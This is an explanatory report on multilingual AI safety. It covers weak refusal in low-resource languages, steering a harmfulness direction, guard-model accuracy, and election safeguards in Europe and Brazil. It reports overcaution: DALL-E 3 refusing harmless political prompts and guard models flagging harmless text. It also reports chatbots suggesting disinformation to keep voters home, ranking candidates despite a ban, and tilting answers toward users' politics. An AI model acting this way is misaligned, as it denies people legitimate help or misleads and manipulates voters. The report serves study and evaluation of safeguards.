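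| Model | Harmful refused: high-resource | Harmful refused: medium-resource | Harmful refused: low-resource | Harmless refused: low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 5.9% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% | 9.8% |

In high-resource languages, the models refused only about 1% of harmless requests. Some individual results differed greatly from the averages. Llama refused only 57.0% of harmful requests in Japanese, a high-resource language. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones, so it was no more likely to refuse a harmful request than a harmless one.

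### Reading harmfulness from a model's activity

As a model processes a request, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Aziz and colleagues took the activations at the last token of each request, in a middle layer. They averaged them over harmful requests, averaged them over harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a direction, v, that points from typical harmless requests towards typical harmful ones. After scaling v to a length of 1, they could score any request:

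harmfulness score of a request = h · v

h is the list of activations for the request, and the dot means multiplying h and v number by number and adding the results. The team calculated v from only the ten high-resource languages, then used it to score requests in the other 13.

The scores still distinguished harmful from harmless requests. The researchers measured this with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, including several in which the model rarely refused. But the same harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, so fewer reached the range in which the models usually refuse.

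With invented numbers, suppose that a model refuses whenever the score is above 5.

| Invented request | Score in English | Score in Khmer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful 1 | 9 | 6 |
| Harmful 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Harmful 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Harmless 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Harmless 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Harmless 3 | 1 | −1 |

In English, the model refuses all three harmful requests. In Khmer it refuses only the first, even though every harmful request still scores higher than every harmless one (an AUC of 1). A cut-off of 2 would separate the harmful Khmer requests from the harmless ones. If the model could not detect harm in Khmer at all, harmful and harmless requests would have similar scores, and no cut-off would separate them. Real models have no explicit cut-off, and their scores overlap more than these do.

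To check whether the score affects refusals, the team strengthened the harmfulness signal inside Qwen while it processed harmful requests. Qwen then refused more often in low-resource languages, but it needed a larger boost to reach the highest refusal rate than it did in high-resource languages. This is good evidence for the second explanation, because the boost doesn't add to the model's knowledge of Khmer.

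This evidence is not conclusive, though. Some requests were not refused no matter how strong the signal was. In addition, the harmful requests came from collections of dangerous instructions and the harmless ones from a general set of everyday tasks, so the score may partly reflect topic or style. The classifier described below, which builds on the same idea, also worked well on two other sets of harmful requests, but the team again paired them with the everyday tasks.

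### Evidence from Africa, Belarus and Central Asia

In August 2026, Oppong and colleagues reported a much weaker signal in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful questions and then rewrote them to suit local culture, which produced a dataset called LoDNA. The team calculated a harmful-minus-harmless direction for English and another for each African language, and measured how much of the English one reappeared:

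retained share = (English direction · other direction) ÷ (English direction · English direction)

If the English direction has a length of 4 and the Twi direction extends 0.3 along it, the retained share is 7.5%. A negative share means that the difference between harmful and harmless requests in that language points slightly away from the English direction.

For literal translations, the share retained was below 10% in 11 of 12 language-model pairs and negative in six of them. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27.3%. Rewriting the questions in local wording made little difference on average. The activations for the literal and rewritten questions were nearly parallel, and the models had only about a 1% chance of starting a standard refusal to either version.

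Oppong and colleagues interpret this to mean, much as Aziz and colleagues would, that the models represent the concepts but do not connect them to refusal. Some of their examples fit this interpretation, such as Mistral's fluent Swahili answer to a harmful request. But many outputs were repetitive or garbled, especially in Twi and Amharic, which suggests that the models often did not understand the question. The researchers call their evidence correlational and warn that models break Amharic text into so many fragments that this may distort the measurements.

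*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, published by Anastasiia Ivanova in October 2026, tested Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik in one model, Qwen2.5 14B. Ivanova measured how well harmful and harmless requests formed separate clusters in the model's activations, from 0 (heavy overlap) to 1 (clean separation). She then added the English refusal signal to see whether it would restore refusals.

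| Language | Harmful requests not refused | With the English signal added | Separation of harmful and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | not applicable | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | not reported | 0.085 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.046 |

The results for Belarusian were much like those for English. The model separated harmful from harmless requests fairly well, and the English signal made it refuse nearly all the harmful ones, which fits the second explanation. In Bashkir and Tajik, the model separated the requests poorly and the same signal worked only partly, so poor recognition probably plays a larger role. The model may do better in Belarusian because the language is close to Russian, which has far more text online.

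All three studies found that small models refuse poorly in most of the low-resource languages tested, and that the English or high-resource signal carries over much better to some languages than to others. How well it carries over also depends on the model. Swahili retained 27.3% of the English signal in Llama, but its share was negative in Mistral and Qwen.

The two studies' results conflict on how much of the signal survives. A small retained share is compatible with a high AUC. If harmful Twi requests scored only 0.3 points above harmless ones, but scores within each group varied by only 0.1, the groups would still be easy to tell apart. A negative share is harder to reconcile with the results of Aziz and colleagues, because it means harmful requests score lower on average than harmless ones. For Swahili in Qwen2.5, one study found that the signal still separated the requests, while the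 other found a slightly negative share.

The methods differ in ways that could explain this. Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages to find the direction and chose the layer where it had the most effect on refusals, whereas Oppong and colleagues used only English and reported their main results from layer 16. Ivanova found that the signals in Bashkir and Tajik were most similar to the English one at other layers, so measuring at a single layer could miss a signal in another. The prompts also differed, and nobody has yet run both measurements on the same prompts and models.

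Each explanation is therefore probably right for some languages and models. A model often detects the harm without refusing when it handles the language fairly well, but may not detect the harm at all when it barely handles the language. All the models in these studies had between 7 and 14 billion parameters, and larger ones may work differently.

### Repairs and their costs

Aziz and colleagues used their diagnosis to build a fix that needs no retraining. A small classifier uses the model's activations to label each request harmful or harmless, with a cut-off adjusted using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the language. The system then strengthens the harmfulness signal for requests labelled harmful and weakens it for the others to limit over-blocking. In the invented Khmer example, adding 3 points to every request that scores above 2 would lift all three harmful requests past 5.

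The table shows refusal selectivity (harmful minus harmless), averaged over six low-resource languages.

| Model | Without repair | Cut-off from high-resource languages only | With 32 + 32 local examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 points | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

Refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2% on average, and refusals of harmless ones from 9.9% to 12.7%. This is a clear improvement, but selectivity in the high-resource languages was about 87 points without any repair. Without the local examples, the repair made Llama worse. General ability hardly changed, and answers took at most about 2% longer.

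The increase in over-blocking was uneven. In Sinhala, Qwen's refusals of harmless requests rose from 11.6% to 25.6%. A competing method, AdaSteer, did far worse with the same data, with 52.8% of harmless requests refused and an average selectivity of only 6.8 points. The repair also requires access to the model's activations, which outside users of a closed chatbot do not have.

The remaining failures had different causes in different models. In Gemma, the classifier had wrongly classed 93.7% of the failed requests as harmless, so a better classifier should help. In Qwen, the classifier had correctly flagged 67.8% of the failed requests but the model still did not refuse them, a problem that a better cut-off would not fix.

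Retraining can go further, but it does not help every language. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) tests a method for transferring a model's safe behaviour in English to other languages, and compares it with ordinary fine-tuning on multilingual safety data. The ordinary fine-tuning cut Qwen3 8B's unsafe-response rate on MultiJail from 12.7% to 3.8% in Arabic and from 22.2% to 8.9% in Bengali, but raised it from 19.7% to 35.9% in Javanese and left it at about 95% in Swahili. On a second test, results improved slightly in Javanese and again hardly changed in Swahili. The Swahili rate is so far above the others that part of it may come from how the test scores poor or irrelevant replies.

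Krasnodębska and colleagues compared English safety data with data in 12 European languages. Language models wrote the prompts and answers in each language. Each harmful prompt came with a refusal and a harmful answer, and the team trained Llama models to prefer the refusal, without using a reward model. They started from versions of Llama that had mostly stopped refusing, to make the effect of the new data easy to see.

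| Training data | Examples | Unsafe responses, Llama 3.1 8B | Unsafe responses, Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.5% | 5.1% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| Standard Llama, for comparison | not applicable | 10.3% | 3.0% |

The paper concludes that English data is not enough, but its results support this only for the larger model. After English-only training, the 70B model still gave unsafe responses 19.8% of the time in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak, compared with 1.5% and 0.7% after training in all 12 languages. For the 8B model, English-only training worked better on average than training in all 12. The comparison also favours the multilingual set, which had 12 times as many examples as the English set.

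Training in all 12 languages did not lower the model's score on a standard knowledge test. But every training example taught the model to refuse. The test would detect a model that refused everything, but probably not one that had started refusing borderline questions. All 12 languages are European and fairly well supported by translation software, which the team used to prepare its starting material. The same approach would be harder in Igala or Twi, because models write poorly in those languages and fewer tools exist to check the results.

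The most ambitious proposal is to build safety into the main training run. Lucas and colleagues recommend this and cite 78–89% reductions in harm from a technique called safety context distillation. However, those figures come from the paper on Aya, a multilingual model that the paper's title describes as "instruction finetuned". The safety step therefore seems to have come after the main run. If so, the result is evidence that later training can work.

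## Do separate content filters work in every language, and what do they block by mistake?

When a model fails to refuse a harmful request in Swahili, a separate filter might still block the request or the answer. Many of these filters are guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe. A company can add one to a chatbot without retraining the chatbot. But the guard model has to learn to recognize harmful text in each language, and much of its training material is translated.

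### Building a guard model

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese lab Qwen built a guard model. The team first wrote a policy with categories such as violence, self-harm and politically sensitive topics. It then collected about 1.19 million requests and answers, many of them written by language models. Some requests came in pairs with similar wording, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the guard model would not treat "make" as a sign of danger. Several Qwen models labelled the examples by vote, and a translation model translated content into 15 more languages. The team then trained its existing Qwen3 models on this data.

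Qwen3Guard also has a "controversial" label for borderline cases. To find these, its developers trained stricter and more lenient versions and looked for examples that those versions labeled differently. A company can run Qwen3Guard in strict mode, which counts controversial text as unsafe, or in loose mode, which counts it as safe.

PolyGuard covers 17 languages, but 1.47 million of its 1.91 million training examples come from machine translation of an English dataset (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, *PolyGuard*, 2025). The rest are mostly real conversations with chatbots. Each translation keeps the label of its English original, on the assumption that the two are equally harmful.

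The team checked this assumption on 50 examples per language, with three annotators for each. The majority labels for the English and translated versions nearly always matched, with an average agreement of 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Japanese was lowest at 0.76. However, the annotators agreed much less with each other about what was harmful (0.46). Translation therefore seems to have preserved the labels fairly well, but the labels themselves were often debatable. Kumar and colleagues say the method doesn't extend to low-resource languages because it depends on good translation models.

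### What "119 languages" means

The Qwen team says that Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects. Chinese makes up 26.6% of its training data and English 21.9%, and 13 languages together account for 94%. For most of the 119, it probably had little or no safety training and relies on what the underlying Qwen3 model had already learned about the language. *CREST* (2025) relies even more on transfer between languages, with a guard model for 100 languages that was trained on data translated into 13.

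Tests cover fewer languages than the claims do. Zhao and colleagues report results in 40 languages for requests and 17 for answers. They use the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are really harmful) with recall (the share of harmful items that the filter flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A filter can have high precision because it flags very little. In *SingGuard* (2026), 95.5% of the prompts that Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged on RTP-LX, a multilingual test of toxic prompts, were harmful (its precision), but it caught only 29.4% of the harmful prompts (its recall). Its F1 score, which combines the two, was 45.0%.

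The table shows F1 scores that Zhao and colleagues measured on the same test.

| Guard model | English | Arabic | Average of 30 less common languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 92.1 | 88.4 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 74.8 | 43.5 | 43.9 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.2 | 84.9 | 78.6 |
| WildGuard 7B | 93.9 | 17.3 | 37.5 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 95.4 | 21.1 | 35.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 46.6 | 46.0 |

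WildGuard and NemoGuard, trained mainly on English data, had the best scores in English and some of the worst in other languages. Llama Guard 3 had almost no gap between English and other languages because it scored badly in all of them. Multilingual training helps, even when most of the data is translated. The choice of mode matters as much as the choice of guard model. A company that runs Qwen3Guard in loose mode to avoid over-blocking loses some protection in English and far more in other languages.

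A filter's score can also vary widely between tests. *SingGuard* reports that Qwen3Guard 8B in loose mode had an F1 score of 84.1 on PolyGuard's multilingual prompts and 52.0 on RTP-LX. PolyGuard scored 72.1 in English and only 35.3 in other languages on XSafety, but 93.9 in English and 86.4 in other languages on MultiJail.

Some of the tests are translations. *AprielGuard* (2025), for example, machine-translated English tests into eight languages. Such tests measure how well a guard model handles translated English, which may differ from how people write in those languages.

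At least one guard model performs almost equally well across the languages it covers. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports average F1 scores of 0.88 in ten Indian languages and 0.89 in English. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) found a wider gap between languages in a small comparison of a Qwen guard model with human annotators. The model agreed with the annotators on all 50 Korean examples, but on 86% of the Bengali and Telugu examples and 70% of the Swahili ones. The annotators read the answers in Korean translation, so translation errors may explain some of the disagreement.

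### Hate without slurs, and harmless sentences that resemble hate

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) argue in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* that filters rely too much on vocabulary and too little on what a message does. They say this makes filters miss harmful messages and flag harmless ones. Their example is "don't tell your mum about our chats", which is alarming when an unknown adult sends it to a 13-year-old but harmless when her older sister sends it about a surprise present.

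No public dataset has such pairs for grooming or scams, so the team tested hate speech instead. It used public test sets in 11 languages, with cases that native-speaking experts had written or validated. About 140 sentences per language were hateful but contained no slur or explicit insult. Several hundred others were harmless but resembled hate, for instance by quoting a hateful statement to criticise it. The team ran a word list, an older toxicity classifier, PolyGuard and two sizes of Qwen3Guard on them all. The table gives results for the two larger guard models, with Qwen3Guard in loose mode.

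| Language | Hate missed: Qwen3Guard 8B | Hate missed: PolyGuard | Harmless flagged: Qwen3Guard 8B | Harmless flagged: PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8.6% | 0.7% | 26.2% | 60.7% |
| Spanish | 9.3% | 4.3% | 30.5% | 63.5% |
| Polish | 18.6% | 2.9% | 31.1% | 63.9% |
| Mandarin | 24.3% | 5.7% | 23.0% | 61.2% |
| Arabic | 63.4% | 15.9% | 28.7% | 69.0% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 77.1% | 40.0% | 19.9% | 56.7% |

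Both guard models missed the most hate in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, although PolyGuard's training covered both languages. The sentences were not unusually hard to judge, since native speakers' accuracy, averaged over hateful and harmless cases, was 86% in Arabic and 92% in Hindi. The guard models ranked a hateful sentence above a harmless one only 59% of the time in Arabic and 54% in Hindi, where guessing would give 50%.

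The larger Qwen3Guard model had a wider gap between languages than the small one. Between the versions with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters, Arabic rose only from 55% to 59% and Hindi stayed at 54%, while the average for the other nine languages rose from 65% to 81%.

Hindi also had the fewest false alarms, but the filters flagged less of everything in Hindi, so this doesn't mean they treated Hindi speakers best.

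Sabadin and colleagues claim that PolyGuard both over-blocks and under-protects Arabic speakers more than speakers of nearly any other language. The evidence for under-protection is good, because the rates of missed hate speech differed between languages by much more than chance would produce. The evidence for extra over-blocking is weak, because false-alarm rates differed between languages by at most 12.3 points, and by the paper's own test, chance alone would produce a difference of about 12.6. The results do show that PolyGuard heavily over-blocks harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, and that it does so in every language tested, including English.

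There are other reasons for caution. The developers built these guard models to judge requests to a chatbot, not to moderate hate speech. The hateful sentences came from only about 20 templates per language. The study covered 11 languages, but none with very little digital text. All three researchers have ties to Tuteliq, which develops behavioural detection, although they tested only public models on public data and none of the company's products.

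### Dialects, mixed languages and local insults

A filter that learned mainly from standard English can go wrong in several ways. The table gives simple examples.

| Kind of writing | Example | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect | "My cousin finna kill it on stage tonight" | The filter flags "kill", though the sentence predicts a great performance |
| Mixed language | "Party toh bomb thi, yaar" (the party was great, mate) | The filter flags "bomb" and misreads the Hindi around it |
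| Reclaimed word | "We fought hard for queer rights" | The filter flags a word that other people use as an insult |
| Local insult | Calling a classmate a "banana" | The filter lets an ethnic insult pass as a fruit |

Sabadin and colleagues cite 2019 research in which models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Human annotators labelled fewer tweets offensive when the researchers told them which dialect a tweet was probably in. Some of the bias therefore came from the labels. More data labelled the same way would not remove it, and English already has more data than any other language.

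Newer systems still have trouble with reclaimed words and criticism of hate. In loose mode, the small Qwen3Guard flagged 52% of harmless English sentences with reclaimed slurs, and about 65% of sentences that quoted or mentioned hate in order to oppose it. In strict mode, it flagged 78–85% of all the harmless sentences that resembled hate speech in ten of the languages. Strict mode narrows the gap in detecting toxic prompts, but apparently it also wrongly flags much of what people write when they discuss hate or respond to it.

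The evidence on mixed languages is less consistent. PolyGuard's F1 score fell from 94.1 on one set of English prompts to 88.6 on a mixed-language version. On another set, it scored 87.9 in English, 85.1 on mixed text and 83.0 on full translations. Familiar English words in a mixed sentence may help a filter in some cases and cause errors in others.

### Translating everything into English first

A company could translate each message into English and run an English filter on the translation. It would then have to maintain only one filter, and English filters are usually the strongest.

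An experiment with Urdu suggests that translating posts into English first could catch some harm that filters now miss. In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) asked five general-purpose models to label posts as hateful, offensive or normal, once in Urdu and once in English translation. The share of labels that changed ranged from 15.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 31.6% for Qwen2.5 7B. Each model labelled between 2.4% and 9.9% of posts harmful in English but normal in Urdu. The paper treats these posts as missed harm, but it compares each model's two labels with each other, not with a human label, so some of the extra flags could be false alarms caused by translation.

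Translation quality made a large difference. On a sample of 125 posts, GPT-4o changed 12.0% of its labels when the posts were translated into English with Google Translate and 24.8% when they were translated with NLLB, an open translation model.

In *Translate, then Detect* (2025), Meta researchers used human labels to compare, for each language, the best pairing of a translation system and an English classifier with the best classifier that worked directly in that language. Translation did better in 13 of 16 languages when the direct classifier had been trained on a different kind of text from the test data, such as video comments instead of social media posts. When a classifier trained on the same kind of local text was available, translation did better in only three of seven languages.

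Translation had an advantage in the main comparison because the researchers could choose among several translation systems as well as several classifiers, but it still did better in 12 of 16 languages when they kept the direct classifier the same. A bigger problem is that translation helped more in languages with more text and better translations, so it helps least in the languages where filters most need improvement. The classifiers were also older and smaller than guard models like PolyGuard, so the comparison doesn't show whether translation would outperform those.

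Translation can also remove the harm a filter is meant to detect. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) distinguishes deleted toxicity, where the translation is less toxic than the original, from added toxicity, where it is more toxic. The paper concentrates on added toxicity because translation users complain about it more. In a safety filter, added toxicity causes over-blocking, while deleted toxicity lets harmful messages through. MultiJail's mistranslated Bengali question about hot-wiring a car is an example of deleted toxicity. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) warns that translation is especially at risk of changing the meaning of dialect and mixed-language text, on which direct filters already perform poorly.

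A chatbot used to translate text for a filter may refuse to translate toxic text, which leaves the filter with nothing to check. In Meta's experiments, extra training on translation greatly reduced these refusals but could make toxicity detection worse in low-resource languages.

A company can translate training data instead of translating every live message. *CultureGuard* (2025) adapted English examples to other cultures before translating them. It then translated each example back into English and kept it only if an English guard model gave it the same safety label as before. This removes many bad translations, but it could also remove good local examples that the English guard model doesn't understand.

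Translating text before filtering it is a sensible stopgap for a language that has good translation software but no filter of its own. Where people have labelled enough local text, a filter trained on that text is usually better.

### Harmless political pictures that DALL-E 3 refused

Image generators can over-block depending on the country a prompt names, as well as its language. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) tested three generators with 280 descriptions of ordinary subjects, such as a living room or an opposition politician. It used each description in English without a country, and then in 31 combinations of language and country. For example, a prompt about China was in Chinese and named China.

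DALL-E 3, an OpenAI model that the team tested in January 2025, mostly refused prompts about politics.

| Country or territory, and language of the prompt | Political prompts that DALL-E 3 refused |
|---|---|
| China, Simplified Chinese | 72% |
| Taiwan, Traditional Chinese | 66% |
| Ukraine, Ukrainian | 52% |
| Russia, Russian | 50% |
| English-speaking countries, English | under 17% |

A teacher in Taipei who wanted pictures for a lesson on government would have had far more trouble than one in Sydney. Rates were high for Taiwan and Ukraine, which are both democracies, so the filter was not simply avoiding pictures of authoritarian governments. But the problem was narrow. Only 20 of the 280 descriptions were about politics, and across all subjects DALL-E 3 produced no picture after up to 25 attempts for only 152 of 8,960 prompts.

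The prompts' language and the country they mentioned changed together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. DALL-E 3 translated every prompt into English before drawing, so the mention of China may have mattered more than the Chinese text. Sending "an opposition politician in China" in English, and the same prompt about Australia in Chinese, would help separate the two effects. The refusals also don't measure how well the filter stopped harmful political pictures, since the descriptions were harmless.

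DALL-E 3 is now an old model, and the newer generators in the study behaved differently. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 refused no more than 20% of prompts on any subject and showed no major differences between countries. Google's Imagen 4, tested in March 2026, produced a picture for every prompt.

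## Do chatbots' election safeguards protect voters equally across countries and languages?

In 2024, after tests had embarrassed both companies, Microsoft and Google added filters that replaced their chatbots' answers to many election questions with a standard message. The message in Microsoft's Copilot sent users to Bing, the company's search engine. Around the Swiss federal election and two German state elections of October 2023, about 30% of Copilot's answers to election questions had contained factual errors. The following spring, the Dutch news programme Nieuwsuur asked chatbots for campaign advice, and Copilot suggested anonymously spreading false information about the EU to keep Dutch voters at home.

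The standard message made the filter unusually easy to audit, because researchers could count how often the message appeared without judging any answers. AI Forensics, a nonprofit that investigates algorithms, did such a count in July 2024.

### Copilot's filter in ten languages

In *Chatbots* (2024), Romano, Stanusch and colleagues tested Copilot with 100 questions that voters might ask, half about the European Parliament election that had just taken place and half about the coming US presidential election. They translated the questions into nine other languages, had native speakers check the translations, and sent every version to Copilot twice from internet addresses in the Netherlands. The table shows how often Copilot's filter blocked the answer.

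| Language of the question | EU election | US election |
|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 96% |
| Polish | 80% | 68% |
| Italian | 74% | about 50% |
| French | 72% | 74% |
| Spanish | 58% | about 50% |
| German | 28% | about 20% |
| Romanian | 20–30% | 64% |
| Swedish | 20–30% | about 50% |
| Greek | 20–30% | about 20% |

The filter blocked far less in German than in Polish, even though German is a high-resource language with more native speakers in the EU than any other, so a shortage of text cannot explain this pattern. The filter seems to have reacted to particular words. When the researchers varied the name of the election in a smaller set of questions, Copilot blocked 81% of those with "European parliamentary" and 62% of those with "Euro". For the US election, it blocked 98% of those with "US presidential" and 84% of those with just "US". Microsoft may have compiled a fuller list of terms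 in some languages than in others, which could explain the differences between languages, but outsiders could not see how the filter worked.

Twenty of the questions about each election were identical except for the election they named. Copilot blocked 55% of these for the EU and 53% for the US, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the rates differed widely within some languages. In Italian, Copilot blocked 95% of the matched questions about the EU and half of those about the US, while in Spanish the US rate was 39 percentage points higher than the EU rate. In English, it blocked all the matched questions about both elections. Romano and colleagues see "Anglo-tropism" in Microsoft's approach to safety. Their results support a bias toward English but not toward American elections, which got no more protection overall than European ones.

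Google's filter was far more consistent across languages. Gemini blocked 98 of 100 questions in English, German, Polish, Dutch and Romanian, and both exceptions were in German. The researchers ran this smaller test by hand, but it shows that a company could cover at least these five languages. ChatGPT had no election filter and answered most of the questions in depth. One answer wrongly stated that voting in European elections is not compulsory in any EU country.

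Google had put the filter only in its consumer chatbot. Other companies can build Gemini models into their own products through a programming interface, or API. When the team sent ten English requests about campaigning through the API, none of the three Gemini models it tested had an election filter. Two of them and three OpenAI models gave direct advice on how to dissuade Dutch people from voting. So even in English, someone using another company's app built on Gemini could have had much weaker protection than someone using Google's own chatbot.

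More blocking is not always better for voters, because the 100 questions were harmless. Suppose 30% of the answers that got past Copilot's filter contained errors, as in 2023, and the rate was the same in every language. Out of 100 questions about the EU election, an English speaker would have got 10 answers, three wrong and seven right. A German speaker would have got 72, about 22 wrong and 50 right. Whether the German speaker was worse off depends on how much damage a wrong answer does and whether people who get no answer look elsewhere. The choice between caution and helpfulness depended on the user's language, apparently by accident, which is hard to defend.

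### Brazil's ban on voting advice

Brazil held presidential, state and congressional elections in October 2026. It is among the top three countries for weekly ChatGPT use, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brazil Is Preparing for Its First Real AI Election*. In March, the country's Superior Electoral Court adopted Resolution 23.755, which forbids AI providers from ranking, recommending, suggesting or prioritising candidates or parties, even when a user asks. Their systems also may not express opinions about candidates or favour any of them indirectly. Companies therefore had to make a safeguard defined by a public authority work in Portuguese.

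*Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet* (Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues, 2026) describes the resolution as a mixture of important advances and problematic points. *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026) argues against a blanket ban because a chatbot can explain the options at a voter's own level of knowledge, whereas websites that match voters with parties mostly attract people who already follow politics. Erikson would prefer independent audits of the advice.

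The ban had little visible effect at first. Weeks later, AFP's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026) reported that ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini still ranked candidates when a journalist asked who was best. ChatGPT called Tarcísio de Freitas and Romeu Zema "technically" the best options, although Freitas, the governor of São Paulo, had ruled out running. President Lula ranked between second and fifth. Flávio Bolsonaro, his main rival in the polls, ranked last or did not appear. OpenAI told AFP that it trains ChatGPT not to favour candidates, and Google said that Gemini's answers respond to users' prompts and do not necessarily reflect the company's views. The resolution sets no specific penalties, but a lawyer told AFP that the court could order daily fines and companies could challenge the amounts.

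AFP's report gives examples but no counts. *Boca de IA* (2026), a more systematic test by the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio), put a dozen questions to seven chatbots in March, before the ban, and again in May. The questions included who the candidates were, who would make the best president or governor, and whether Brazil's voting machines are reliable. The researchers used a new free account for each chatbot and a new conversation for each question. The table shows how many answers ranked or prioritised candidates.

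| Chatbot | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% |
| Average | 66% | 78% |

Meta AI accounts for the whole increase in the average, which ITS Rio points out is the opposite of what the court wanted. Without Meta AI, the average falls slightly, from 77% to 74%. Meta AI was still blocking election questions in March, and ITS Rio thinks the change may be explained by Meta replacing the model behind it in early April. If so, Brazilian voters lost a safeguard because of a product update, just after their electoral court had made that kind of safeguard compulsory. Most of the other changes are too small to mean much. The May percentages are consistent with 11 answers per chatbot, so ChatGPT's apparent rise could come from a single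 answer.

Because no court had yet interpreted the ban, the researchers counted any ranking as a breach, whatever it was based on. This included an answer in which Claude declined to name the best candidate for president, said that the decision belonged to the voter, and then described the leading names in the polls. Grok went much further, advising users to consider Ronaldo Caiado the candidate with the best proven record of reducing violence at state level. Asked about the best candidate for governor of São Paulo, Perplexity named the "strongest" one, citing polls and the odds on a prediction market. The month before, Brazil had banned such markets from offering contracts on elections.

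The choice of definition may explain why the court's own staff judged the chatbots much less harshly. On 2 September, the court's unit against disinformation told electoral prosecutors that AI tools had shown "extremely responsible behavior" when people asked them for recommendations, according to The Brazilian Report's *Chatbots refuse to pick a candidate for Brazilian voters* (2026). A chatbot that declines to endorse anyone and then lists the front-runners would pass a test of whether it made a recommendation, but fail if every ranked list counts. The companies may also have changed their systems between May and September. The Brazilian Report considered the court too generous and cited a newer study reporting that eight chatbots mostly got the facts of the election right but still cast doubt on the voting machines. That failure is worrying because false claims about the machines are common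 in Brazil.

### Wrong answers in Portuguese

Some of the factual errors in Brazil were basic. In the March round, ITS Rio found that Perplexity gave false information in 15% of its answers and once denied that Brazil had a presidential election in 2026. DeepSeek listed a social organisation, Frente pela Vida, as a candidate. Meta AI could not find any candidates "for this year" in its most recent sources.

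By May, errors of this kind had disappeared, but the overall error rate was still 4%. The three answers that ITS Rio counted as false included outdated party memberships, such as placing Caiado in a party he had left. The count may be too low. ITS Rio lists no false answers from Claude, but Claude's answer about the best president said that the election was not "this year" and, in the same sentence, that it was 2026 and the vote would take place in October 2026.

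Ekō, an international campaign organisation, found more errors using different questions. Lopes (2026), in *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo*, reports that Ekō created three fictional voters, one right-wing, one progressive and one neutral. Between 24 June and 1 July, it asked four chatbots the same 25 questions about voting rules, candidates, conspiracy theories and election news, then checked the answers against the law, court decisions, official information and press reports.

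| Chatbot | Answers partly or wholly incorrect |
|---|---|
| Meta AI | 24% |
| ChatGPT | 12% |
| Grok | 12% |
| Gemini | 8% |

If these rates refer to the 25 questions, Gemini got two wrong and ChatGPT three, a difference too small to show which is more accurate. Meta AI's higher rate is more likely to reflect a real difference. The mistakes concerned election deadlines and voters' rights as well as candidates, so some could have affected whether someone was able to vote.

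The chatbots also recommended candidates, and in some cases the answer changed with the voter's political profile. This probably happens outside Brazilian elections too. La Banca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization*, reports that researchers at the State University of Campinas tested 21 language models and found that all of them shifted their answers towards the user's political bias. Such shifts make the ban harder to check, because a test from a new account, like ITS Rio's, can miss recommendations that appear only after a user has revealed their views.

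### What the companies promised, and what Facebook let through

Before the election, 66 Brazilian civil-society organisations and research groups reviewed the published policies of social networks, messaging apps and AI companies. Conectas' *Digital platforms still fail to protect the integrity of elections, study says* (2026) summarises the results. The reviewers could not find a specific election policy for Grok or for Llama, Meta's older family of models. Google's information about Gemini was spread over several pages. ChatGPT and Claude had election policies, but OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed too little about risk assessments, audits and how well the safeguards worked. The reviewers scored each service on how accessible its rules were, whether users could report problems, and how open it was about measures for Brazil. No service got full marks on all three, and Grok averaged zero.

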